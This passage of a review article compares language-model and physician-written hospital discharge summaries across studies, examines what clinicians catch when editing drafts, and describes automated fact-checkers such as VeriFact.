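Smaller studies are just as divided. At Stony Brook University in New York State, hospital doctors scored internal medicine summaries written by GPT-4o and by physicians. According to *Towards Inpatient Discharge Summary Automation via Large Language Models*, GPT-4o's summaries were better in quality and readability and about as factual and complete. In a South Korean study with six emergency physicians and 50 cases, unedited model drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for manually written notes, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine.

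In other studies, physicians did better. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, three blinded evaluators rated medical histories for 20 children's orthopaedic cases. The physicians' texts averaged 5.2 points and the model's 4.5, with the widest gap in the description of the accident. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a study of notes that accompany patients from the emergency department to a ward, raters gave the top mark for correctness to 90.7% of physicians' notes and 65.3% of the model's. The model's notes also averaged lower for patient safety, at 4.06 compared with 4.50.

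Two studies used simulated patients. In the pilot randomised trial *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, discharge summaries written by a model alone scored lowest in most respects, but about the same as those written by clinicians alone for possible harm. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters gave the model's summary of a primary care record the higher average rating in only 25 of 70 cases.

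These documents differ in purpose and difficulty, so counting the studies on each side would not settle whether models or physicians write better. But these results make it less likely that the three large studies disagree by chance.

### Why the verdicts differ

One difference is whether the raters could see the patient's record. A rater without it can notice a contradiction or an implausible statement, but will miss an invented detail that fits the story. According to one of the simulated primary care summaries, a doctor had decided to increase a diabetes medicine because the patient's control was worsening, which is a common reason. The rater could discover only from the full record that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient was tolerating the drug, and that the repeat blood test had not yet taken place.

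The San Francisco figures give a rough idea of what the Groningen raters might have missed. If GPT-4o had fabricated as often as GPT-4 Turbo did in San Francisco, the 292 summaries would have contained about 67 fabrications. The true number may be much smaller, because the Dutch texts were short and Epic's prompt discouraged unsupported inferences. Physicians' letters can also contain fabrications, and at the San Francisco rate the Groningen letters would have contained about 90.

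Not having the record also affects how raters judge completeness. The Groningen raters saw both summaries of a stay, so they could notice when one mentioned a complication that the other omitted, but they could not detect a pending test result missing from both. Their scores therefore show fairly well how complete the model's summaries were compared with the physician's, but not how much of the important information either included.

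The quality of the physicians' summaries is a more likely explanation for the different results in San Francisco and London than access to the record, which reviewers had in both places. London doctors would not have signed 30% of the clinicians' summaries without major changes, and more than half of the clinicians' plans scored 3 or more for potential harm. In San Francisco, no physician narrative scored 4 or more for overall harm, and the average was 0.36. The scales may differ, and London's reviewers may have been stricter. But strictness alone would not put the model ahead, because stricter reviewers would have marked down both kinds of summary.

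The physicians' texts also came from different groups of doctors. In London, doctors in their first two years after qualifying routinely write discharge summaries. The San Francisco researchers used only narratives by physicians on one specialised hospital service. The Groningen researchers could use only letters that were already final, and fewer than a third of that week's discharges had one. Those letters may have covered simpler cases or come from more organised doctors, which would make the physicians' scores better than usual for the hospital.

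The instructions to the model probably also contributed. The London team revised its prompt with doctors over three rounds and followed national guidance on what a discharge summary should contain. In San Francisco the model received all the notes at once, and the researchers acknowledged that a prompt that emphasised comprehensiveness more might have worked better. *Summarize-then-Prompt* tests an alternative to their method on 50 hospital stays. The model first summarises each note separately, then writes the hospital course from those summaries. Three physicians rated the results 4.28 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.01 when the model read all the notes together. Correctness rose from 4.17 to 4.37, and conciseness did not change significantly.

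An improvement of 0.27 points is substantial compared with the 0.41 points by which the San Francisco model trailed the physicians for comprehensiveness. Different doctors rated different stays, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the method probably caused some of the San Francisco model's omissions. A more powerful model is unlikely to explain the London result, because GPT-4o mini was the smallest of the three models.

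Length affected the ratings in both San Francisco and Groningen. In Groningen, the model's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204. The model's ranged from 68 to 176 words, and the physicians' from 40 to 966. Some of the physicians' variation was surely habit, but a complicated stay needs a longer summary than a simple one. A model that writes about the same amount every time will tend to omit the most from the most eventful stays. Shorter summaries also contain fewer statements that could be wrong, so equal correctness scores do not show that the model was as reliable per statement as the physicians.

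The Groningen scores also had little room to show a difference. Most summaries received 4 or 5 for everything, and raters judged the two versions equally correct in 97.6% of pairs. When a physician's letter has 5 out of 5, the model's version cannot score higher, even if it is slightly better. This ceiling effect, which the researchers acknowledge, may be why the total scores were the same while the yes-or-no question about trust showed a gap of ten percentage points. San Francisco's count of individual errors avoids this problem because it has no upper limit.

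### What physicians know that the notes don't mention

Raters who check summaries against the notes can wrongly penalise physicians for including true facts that were never in the notes, and giving the raters more notes will not fix this. For example, a doctor might agree with Mr A on his last morning that he will stay with his daughter for a week, and record this only in the discharge summary. A reviewer who has only the earlier notes would count this as a fabrication. The San Francisco researchers suggest this as one possible reason why the physicians appeared to fabricate as often as the model, but they add that the physicians may also have misremembered events. In the Japanese summaries that Ando and colleagues traced, about 30% of the unmatched segments on the hospital stay came from no document, so such additions may be quite common.

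Even if all 31 of the physicians' apparent fabrications were true, the conclusion about fabrications would change but the main result would not. The physicians' average would fall from 1.82 errors to 1.51, and the model's average would still be nearly twice that. Reviewers also can't detect some of the model's omissions from the notes. The model could not mention the daughter, and the reviewers would not know that anything was missing. Both effects make the model look better than it would to someone who had been at the bedside.

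The problem is greater in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), which studied the single sentence that opens an emergency doctor's note and gives the patient's background and reason for coming. GPT-4o received a nurse's brief statement of the complaint and chose which notes to read from the patient's previous hospital admission. Without examples, it tended to present old events as part of the new visit, so the researchers added three similar sentences by physicians to its prompt.

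Twenty-one emergency physicians rated 99 pairs of sentences, one physician per pair. The model's sentences averaged 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the original physicians' averaged 3.40. The model also scored higher for completeness and usefulness. The raters preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, a difference that chance could explain. But the raters saw the same earlier notes as the model, while the original physician had spoken to the patient and could have learned facts missing from those notes, for which the raters would have had no evidence. The researchers reduced this problem by removing 12 cases in which the physician's sentence gave a different complaint from the nurse's, but additional facts about the same complaint could still count against the physician.

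Clinicians' knowledge from outside the notes is less likely to explain the London result. It could have made some true statements in their summaries look inaccurate, but it should also have made those summaries more complete, and the reviewers rated them less complete than the model's.

### Longer stays and newer models

The three large studies provide little evidence about the patients whose hospital courses are hardest to write. The San Francisco study included no stay longer than six days, and half of the patients in the London study stayed three days or less. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), by the New York researchers who later had residents edit drafts, used stays of four to eight days. After three weeks in intensive care and two on a ward, a patient's notes contain more handovers, more copied text and more treatments that doctors started and then stopped. A model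 has more details to confuse, but a tired physician may also miss more, so the physicians' advantage could grow or disappear.

London's development study included long stays, averaging 15.2 days. The researchers found no significant relation between length of stay and whether a doctor would sign the summary (P = .29), but they analysed only 48 summaries and could easily have missed a real effect. Yesil also considers the model's performance after several weeks of intensive care an open question.

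OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in 2023 and 2024 and has since replaced them with much stronger models, so the published error rates probably do not apply to drafts from current models. However, omissions persisted in the comparison of ward-round records for poisoned patients, which used the more recent GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Physicians made fewer than half as many omissions as either model. Better models can process more notes reliably, but summarising still requires selecting the facts the next doctor needs.

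### The case for comparable safety

Researchers who consider the drafts comparably safe accept that they contain errors. The San Francisco researchers point out that reviewers rated the two kinds of narrative equal in quality, liked them equally and gave both low scores for potential harm. A physician would also review each draft before it went out. On that basis, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* concludes that drafts may be a viable option for hospitalists. The researchers doubt that the half-point difference in overall harm matters much clinically, because health workers disagree about what the steps of the scale mean.

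The London result supports a stronger version of the argument. Patients do not receive ideal summaries now, so model drafts should be compared with what busy doctors actually write. If the drafts are more complete and less likely to cause harm, a hospital that rejects them because they sometimes contain errors may be choosing the more dangerous option. According to a commentary on the San Francisco study, as reported by JUCM, models could also relieve doctors of some of the paperwork that contributes to burnout, if hospitals introduce them thoughtfully and connect them to the right data.

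This is a reasonable argument for further trials, but the evidence for equal safety is weaker than it may seem. The San Francisco researchers tested for a difference in quality, and failing to detect one does not show that the summaries are equally good. Their comparison of serious errors, six against five, is especially uncertain because such small counts are statistically compatible with the model making anywhere from a third as many serious errors as physicians to five times as many. They did detect a difference in overall harm, with the model's average more than twice the physicians'. If the harm scale is too vague for half a point to matter, a low average on it cannot prove that the drafts are safe.

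The London study's main result is more convincing because it had a larger sample and set its standard in advance. But the result depends on the quality of the summaries that the hospitals were already producing. The same drafts could be an improvement in a hospital where doctors would refuse to sign three in ten of their colleagues' summaries, but worse than the existing summaries in one where nearly all are good. A hospital would need to grade a sample of its own summaries to know which applies. None of the three teams measured what happened to patients, so all their findings on harm are reviewers' estimates.

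The case also relies on the physician who reviews the draft. The reviewers in San Francisco and London had the record and were specifically told to look for faults. A doctor with several patients to discharge before noon may read a fluent draft much less carefully. Such a reader is least likely to notice omissions, which made up most of the model's errors in San Francisco and were its main weakness in Groningen.

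## 2024 to 2026: what clinicians catch when they edit a draft

Hospitals rely on clinicians to correct model drafts. Several research teams have tested this safeguard by having clinicians edit drafts and then checking the results. Editing can improve a weak draft considerably, and clinicians remove many invented statements, but they are much worse at spotting errors that read like ordinary medical prose.

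### A timed editing test in New York

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested a tool that Epic had built into NYU Langone Health's record system. They randomly selected 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days from December 2023. For each stay, they had one hospital course written by the patient's clinicians and another drafted by the tool.

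Ten residents, who are doctors in specialist training, edited both versions in random order without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record, without the discharge narrative, and three minutes to improve each version. They were asked to make each one complete, concise, cohesive and "confabulation-free", which meant free of any false entry, whether inaccurate or fabricated.

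| Average per hospital course | Model's text | Physicians' text |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

Eight hospitalists then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who had written the originals. Two of them rated each pair after ten minutes with the record, which gave 200 ratings. On average, they rated the model's versions 3 points more complete on a scale from −10 to 10. But they judged the physicians' version freer of false statements in 26% of the ratings and the model's in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the other 64.5%. The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 ratings that favoured the physicians' version.

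The result for completeness seems to contradict the San Francisco comparison, in which the model omitted twice as much. One reason may be that the New York standard defined completeness as a thorough account of how the patient arrived, what treatment they had and how the problem resolved. A draft could meet that standard without mentioning a pending test result.

Small and colleagues describe their finding as the first evidence that drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. This is plausible, but their study can't establish it. The hospitalists saw only the edited versions, so nobody knows how many false statements the drafts originally contained or how many the residents removed. The residents may have corrected both kinds of text equally well but started with more errors in the model's drafts. The physicians who wrote the other versions had also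 treated the patients. Subramanian and Rosner point out that the residents did not know the patients, which may have made subtle errors harder to notice, as may the ten-minute limit. Small and colleagues did not grade the remaining errors for harm.

### Errors from summarising summaries

The hospitalists attributed many of the false statements to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues blame the wrong order on how the tool condensed the record. The models of the time could not take in all the notes at once, so the tool worked in stages:

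1. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised each eligible note of more than 500 characters.
2. GPT-4 combined these into a summary of each day.
3. GPT-4 then compared consecutive days and summarised the differences, which the researchers call "daily deltas".
4. The tool wrote the hospital course from the summarised admission note, the first day's summary, the daily deltas and some details about the patient.

The last stage therefore worked without the original notes, and each earlier stage could lose the words that put events in order. Mr A's progress note from day 2 reads "Itchy rash since last night. Stop co-amoxiclav, start doxycycline." A summary might shorten this to "rash, antibiotic changed to doxycycline", which is true but omits when the rash began. The summary of differences between days 1 and 2 might then list a new rash and a new antibiotic without showing which came first. Rashes after new drugs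 are common, so a model writing from that list could wrongly attribute the rash to doxycycline, as in Mr A's fictional draft.

Comparing days can also mislead, because the notes sometimes change on a day when nothing happened to the patient. A doctor may write about an event the day after it happened, or delete a line they have been copying for a week.

Small and colleagues say that newer models can read enough text to make these stages unnecessary. The method in *Summarize-then-Prompt*, which used only one layer of summaries, improved the final text, so summarising is not always harmful.

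### Why few edits can mislead

The researchers measured editing with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. To compare texts of different lengths, they divided it by the length of the longer version:

share edited = d(original, edited) / max(length of original, length of edited)

This measures how much the wording changed, which can differ greatly from how much the change matters. Turning "He should restart ramipril" into "He should not restart ramipril" inserts four characters, including a space. That is about 0.2% of a 1,900-character draft, roughly the average length in New York, but it could protect Mr A's kidneys. Moving a harmless 150-character sentence from the end to the beginning could count as up to 300 edits, or 16%.

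*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined edits to notes that AI had drafted from recorded consultations. Clinicians corrected names, doses and details of tests, but they also turned paragraphs into lists, moved material to other sections and cut repetition.

A low edit count is also ambiguous, because a doctor may make no changes either because the draft is correct or because they didn't read it. Medical Economics (2026) describes an AI scribe pilot in which serious errors were rare and clinicians signed nearly 15% of the notes without changing anything. Most of those notes were probably fine, but we can't tell from the edit count which ones weren't.

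The New York design reduces this problem because the same residents edited both kinds of text under the same limits, so general carelessness would have lowered both figures. Residents may still have read the model's smoother prose less critically.

The difference between 31.5% and 44.8% also needs some care, because the total number of character edits, 617 for the model's text and 782 for the physicians', did not differ significantly (P = .63). The clearest difference was in additions, because a few of the physicians' texts needed a great deal of new material. This is fairly good evidence that the model produced fewer hospital courses that the residents considered badly incomplete. It provides little evidence about accuracy, the one quality on which the hospitalists rated the edited model versions significantly lower.

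### Unsupported additions and wrong abbreviations

Comparing the draft, the final version and the record can show what a reader missed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on medRxiv in October 2026, provides such evidence from a randomised trial at a paediatric emergency department. The researchers assigned 153 children to two groups. Staff assembled discharge documents from templates as usual for one group, while a language model on the hospital's own computers drafted them for the other. Of the 117 cases analysed, 58 had model drafts, and clinicians edited 48 of these.

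The clinicians removed 18 of 22 statements that had no support in the record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. Because these samples are small, the true rates could be anywhere from 60% to 95% for unsupported statements and from 11% to 50% for abbreviations, but the two ranges do not overlap.

A likely reason for the difference is that an invented event conflicts with what the doctor remembers of the visit, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation appears where the reader expects a medical term, next to correct details. In Mr A's draft, "a small pulmonary embolism" is in the right sentence, alongside the correct X-ray and pneumonia details. The notes do contain "PE", so a doctor who quickly compares them with the draft may feel reassured.

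Developers could tell the model to leave abbreviations as they are. That would avoid wrong expansions but leave the interpretation to the family doctor, who is less likely to know the hospital's shorthand. A list of approved expansions would help with most abbreviations, though "PE" would still have two possible expansions.

According to Yesil, raters found no discrepancy they considered seriously consequential in the 117 final records for physicians. This is reassuring about the errors that remained, but only 58 of those records began as drafts, and finding no serious discrepancy in 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The documents also made no difference to how well families understood the visit, the trial's main outcome.

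All of these were discharges from emergency departments, where a visit usually lasts hours and the doctor who signs the document has often examined the child. A doctor discharging an adult after two weeks may have met the patient only in the last few days, and so could not recognise from memory that an event in the first week was invented. Doctors may therefore catch a smaller proportion of unsupported additions in a summary of a hospital course.

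### Edited drafts against unedited ones

Song, Park and colleagues (2025) compared a model's drafts before and after physicians edited them in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, the South Korean study mentioned earlier. They had fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3 on 592 cases from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 other cases and, after an hour's break, edited the model's drafts for the same cases. Three senior emergency physicians rated all the notes without knowing how each had been produced.

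| Average rating (1 to 5) | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Raters found the edited notes more concise but slightly less complete and slightly less correct. The physicians probably cut some details that the raters wanted to keep. The differences are small, and the raters saw each unedited draft six times, once with each physician's notes. When Song and colleagues counted only the first time a rater saw each case, edited and unedited drafts differed significantly only in conciseness. So the physicians may not have made the drafts worse, but there is no sign that they made them more accurate.

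The 50 drafts needed little correction. An audit found omissions in six and a fabrication in one, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the fabrication, and the least experienced physician left it in.

Song and colleagues checked the omissions against the notes the physicians had written by hand, and found that 21 of 36 lacked the same item. They take this as a sign that the missing facts mattered little. But physicians often leave out facts that matter, as the Yale study found for pending results, so an item's absence from both notes can still be a mistake. The audit compared the omissions only with the handwritten notes, so it does not show how often the physicians restored a missing fact while editing.

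The physicians may have restored few omitted facts, because a draft strongly influences which facts the final note contains. Five of the six physicians' edited notes were closer in wording to the draft than to the note they had written themselves about the same patient an hour earlier. *The effect of using a large language model* found the same influence in replies to patients' messages. Doctors wrote 34 words on average without help, while the model's drafts had 169 and the doctors' edited versions had 160.

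A trial in Kyoto gives a more favourable picture of editing. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, discharge summaries that clinicians had edited from drafts scored 7.8 out of 10 for overall quality, compared with 6.0 for unedited drafts and 6.9 for summaries by clinicians alone. The difference between edited drafts and summaries by clinicians alone could be due to chance (P = .12). Seventeen physicians took part, with six simulated eye patients, and one specialist rated all the versions of each case.

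The Kyoto drafts were worse to begin with, so editing had more room to improve them. The physicians there also took longer, about six and a half minutes per summary compared with a median of 32 seconds in Seoul. Half a minute is enough to tidy a short note about a patient the physician has just read about, but hardly enough to check it against the record. The Kyoto physicians' care took up most of the time the tool might have saved. They finished summaries about a minute faster than colleagues writing by hand, a difference that was not statistically significant, and took longer than those colleagues on referral letters.

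### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medical software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. It can lead people to follow incorrect advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For example, a doctor might follow incorrect advice by signing the instruction to restart Mr A's ramipril, or might know about the TB culture but not think of it because the draft never mentions it.

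*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect by planting errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience gave some protection, which fits the observation in Seoul.

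*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to treat heart rhythm or prevent clots.

It is less clear that clinicians trust these drafts because a machine wrote them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced doctors' accuracy whichever label it had. This matters for the New York result because the residents there did not officially know which texts came from a model. Some of what looks like trust in a machine may be the difficulty people ordinarily have in disbelieving a well-written statement. If so, a warning that an AI wrote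 the draft would do little good.

The size of the effect on discharge summaries is unknown, because most experiments with planted errors have tested diagnosis. A radiologist makes one judgement about an image on the screen, whereas a doctor reviewing a hospital course has to check dozens of statements against notes from several days. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites evidence that automation bias increases as checking becomes more complex. But the discharging doctor usually already knows something about the patient, which can help them notice errors in the draft.

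A direct test of what doctors catch would be fairly simple to design. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI judged six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Researchers could similarly add false statements to discharge drafts, delete known facts, and count how many of each the doctors repair. This would also measure how often doctors restore omitted facts, on which the editing studies provide almost no evidence.

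### Training, time and a list made beforehand

*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that NYU Langone's response to its own study includes teaching clinicians that the tool makes errors and which types to expect. Knowing the types should help more than a general warning. A doctor who has heard about the paediatric trial might check every expanded abbreviation, but training doesn't give doctors time to open the notes.

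Small and colleagues acknowledge that their three-minute limit may have been too strict and increased the number of errors that residents missed. The size of any effect is unknown because every resident had the same limit. Comparing editing times in the Seoul and Kyoto studies can't show it either, because the studies differ in too many other ways. A fair test would randomly assign doctors three or ten minutes to review the same drafts. Since a hospital summary takes 15 to 30 minutes to write by hand, a hospital could set aside ten minutes for review and still save time, though a doctor with a full ward may spend those minutes on something more urgent. A pilot at Stanford has since recorded how physicians use drafts during normal work.

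Another approach is to have doctors list key facts before they read the draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to make their own decision first. For a discharge summary, the software could ask the doctor to list pending results, stopped medicines and complications before it displays the draft. Mr A's doctor might then write "TB culture" and notice that the draft lacks it. This is one of the few remedies aimed at omissions, and it would take perhaps a minute. However, doctors can list only what they know or remember, and the research concerned decisions rather than editing.

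### Links to the source notes

Since the New York study, Epic's tool has gained citations that link statements in the draft to clinical notes. Subramanian and Rosner consider this a key feature because it lets busy clinicians find and verify statements more easily. The reasoning is sound, but little direct evidence shows that citations help doctors catch errors.

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients the physicians had only the record, and for others they also had a model's summary of the earlier notes, with its sources listed at the end. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly and took 9.5 minutes with the summary, compared with 88.1% and 10.3 minutes without it. Neither difference was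 statistically significant.

The physicians valued the references for checking, and some asked to be able to see a source by hovering over a statement instead of scrolling to the end. Yet when they had the summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. Verma and colleagues did not test a version without references, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the references prevented any mistakes. The summaries covered the patient's history before admission rather than a hospital stay.

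Links help with some errors more than others. If Mr A's doctor clicks on "He should restart ramipril", the note from day 5 will show at once that the draft is wrong. The invented clinic appointment should have no source, or one that doesn't mention a clinic, and either would be suspicious. The link for the pulmonary embolism leads to the letters "PE", which a hurried reader could take as confirmation. The link for levothyroxine leads to the outdated dose in the admission note, which makes the error look well supported. The draft omits the culture, kidney injury and atrial fibrillation, so there are no links for them.

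A citation can also make a statement seem reliable to someone who never opens it. Research on AI explanations gives some support for this worry. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on an AI, but can reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. A link to the exact line of a note is easy to check, but a link to a four-page consultation may mainly make the statement look supported.

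### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software can also mark the statements most likely to be wrong, so that doctors spend their limited time on those. This could help with a long hospital course, but it may encourage doctors to skip unmarked statements. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites evidence of this danger from breast screening, where incorrect computer prompts led readers to miss cancers they had found without help.

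Suppose a batch of drafts contains ten errors and doctors normally find five. A checker marks six, and the doctors correct all six. If they still read the rest as carefully as before, they will find about two of the other four, for a total of eight. If they stop reading the unmarked text, they will correct only six, which is still an improvement. But if the checker marks only four errors, doctors who read only the marked passages will correct four, one fewer than without help. False alarms would lower the benefit further, because doctors who keep finding nothing wrong with marked statements may begin to ignore the marks. Whether highlighting makes review safer therefore depends largely on how accurately automatic checkers can compare each statement with the record.

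## 2025 to 2026: checking each stated fact against the record

Checking a draft thoroughly takes more time than a busy doctor has. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had 25 clinicians compare single statements from hospital courses with the patients' records. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. A typical draft in the study contained 28 such statements, so a complete check would take more than an hour, whereas the residents in New York had three minutes to edit each text. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, one such judge graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

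### Splitting, retrieving and judging

Most automatic checkers work in three steps:

1. A language model splits the draft into atomic facts, which are single statements that make sense by themselves. It replaces pronouns with names and keeps negations.
2. Search software retrieves the passages of the record most relevant to each fact, because the whole record is often too long to compare with every one.
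3. An LLM judge compares the fact with these passages and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed.

The draft about Mr A, the fictional pneumonia patient, ends: "He should restart ramipril, continue levothyroxine 125 micrograms daily and attend the respiratory clinic in six weeks." A checker that worked as intended would produce these labels:

| Atomic fact | What the search finds | Label | What is actually true |
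|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A should restart ramipril | Day 5: do not restart it until the family doctor has rechecked his kidneys | Contradicted | He should wait |
| Mr A should continue levothyroxine 125 micrograms daily | The admission note lists this dose | Supported | His family doctor had cut the dose to 75 |
| Mr A should attend the respiratory clinic in six weeks | Nothing about a clinic | Not addressed | Nobody made an appointment |

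All three facts are wrong, but the checker flags only two. If its search misses the right note, the checker also gives a true fact the same "Not addressed" label as an invented one.

Splitting can also hide an error. The draft says that Mr A "changed to doxycycline on day 2 and then developed an itchy rash". A model might split this into "Mr A changed to doxycycline on day 2" and "Mr A developed an itchy rash". The notes support both facts, but not the order implied by "and then". The checker can catch this error only if the second fact keeps the order, as in "Mr A developed an itchy rash after changing to doxycycline".

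Models also differ in how many facts they split the same text into. *FactEHR* (2024) compared four models on 2,168 clinical notes, and the number of facts per sentence differed by a factor of up to 2.6, according to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025). This affects any percentage calculated from the facts. If a draft has one false fact and a model splits the rest into nine true ones, 10% of its facts are unsupported, but if another model splits the rest into four, the figure is 20%.

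The labels also vary. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) separates contradicted claims from those missing from the discharge notes. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) uses only "supported" and "not supported", while *CARE* (2026) adds "partial" for facts that are basically right but imprecise. This makes error rates from different checkers hard to compare.

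### How VeriFact searches the record

VeriFact splits both the draft and the patient's notes into facts, and stores each fact from the notes with the type and time of its note. It then runs two searches for every statement in the draft. One compares embeddings, which represent meaning, so it can match "kidney injury" with "renal failure". The other looks for shared words, which helps with drug names. A reranker model compares each result directly with the statement and ranks the results by relevance. The judge, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, receives between 5 and 50 of these facts.

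The number of retrieved facts had the largest effect on how often VeriFact agreed with clinicians. With one of the best settings, their verdicts on atomic facts from model drafts matched 70.9% of the time when the judge received 5 retrieved facts and 88.8% when it received 50. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Searching only the current hospital stay instead of the patient's whole record lowered agreement to 83.6%.

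### Agreement with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on two hospital courses for each of 100 patients in MIMIC-III, the older Boston database. A physician had written one, and Llama 3.1 generated the other from the notes. They split both into atomic facts and, separately, into sentences, which produced 13,290 statements. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the public release of the data, gives a final count of 13,070. Three clinicians labelled each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed, without knowing whether a physician or a model had written it. "Not supported" included contradictions and statements that were only partly right. The majority label became the standard, and further clinicians settled cases where all three disagreed.

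| Source of the statements | Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model draft | Atomic facts | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model draft | Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Physician's text | Atomic facts | 73.3% | about 65% |
| Physician's text | Sentences | 66.6% | about 67% |

Chung and colleagues suggest, from the results on drafts, that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports a slightly higher figure from the later journal version, 93.2% compared with 88.5% among clinicians.

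These comparisons favour VeriFact because they measure its agreement with a majority verdict, which contains fewer mistakes than an individual's, but measure a clinician's agreement with only one other clinician. If there were only two labels and all clinicians made mistakes independently and equally often, two clinicians who agree on 88.5% of statements would each match the majority of three others about 93% of the time. That is better than VeriFact's 88.8% for atomic facts. For sentences, the same calculation gives about 90%, so VeriFact's 92.7% may still be an advantage. Overall, VeriFact seems roughly as good as one clinician at this task, but not clearly better.

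As with the emergency summaries, overall agreement was high, but clinicians often disagreed about errors, so the standard is least reliable for the statements that matter most. When at least one clinician had called an atomic fact from a draft "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed on it only 34.0% of the time. If two of the three clinicians agree and the third does not, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so a figure this close to a third means the three were rarely unanimous about an error.

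VeriFact was especially poor at separating "not supported" from "not addressed", and used the first label too often. When the researchers merged the two labels, its agreement on atomic facts from physicians' texts rose from about 65% to 79.2%. The distinction is useful because a doctor can correct a contradiction from the notes, but a statement the notes don't address may be invented or may be something the doctor has just learned from the patient. Chung and colleagues warn that performance may fall when clinicians add such knowledge to a draft, so a hospital would get more reliable results by checking the draft before the doctor edits it.

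### When judges make mistakes

In one example from the study, a draft about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct contained 30 atomic facts, and VeriFact marked 27 of them as supported. It correctly flagged a statement that doctors had given him a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure.

In a less reassuring example, VeriFact checked the statement that a patient's confusion came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. A nurse had recorded the mix-up, but the physicians' notes gave an infection as the cause. VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported" when the seven retrieved facts were in order of relevance and "supported" when they were in order of time, even though none of them identified Ambien as the cause of the confusion. A verdict that changes with the order of the facts is a poor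 basis for a clinical decision, although the order made little difference on average.

Some errors come from splitting the text into atomic facts. One draft listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of various conditions, including an infection around the eyes. The model turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that test can't show. Splitting into atomic facts still worked better than using the physicians' whole sentences. Of those sentences, 19.8% were too vague or incomplete to be true or false, or were questions or instructions, compared with 0.4% of the atomic facts.

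Judges do better with short, well-chosen evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people labelled 70 pairs, each containing a clinical claim and a quotation offered as proof, so the task required no search through a long record. One person agreed with the judge on 91.4% of pairs and the other on 88.6%, and they agreed with each other on 91.4%. In all 14 disagreements with the judge, it had chosen the stricter label.

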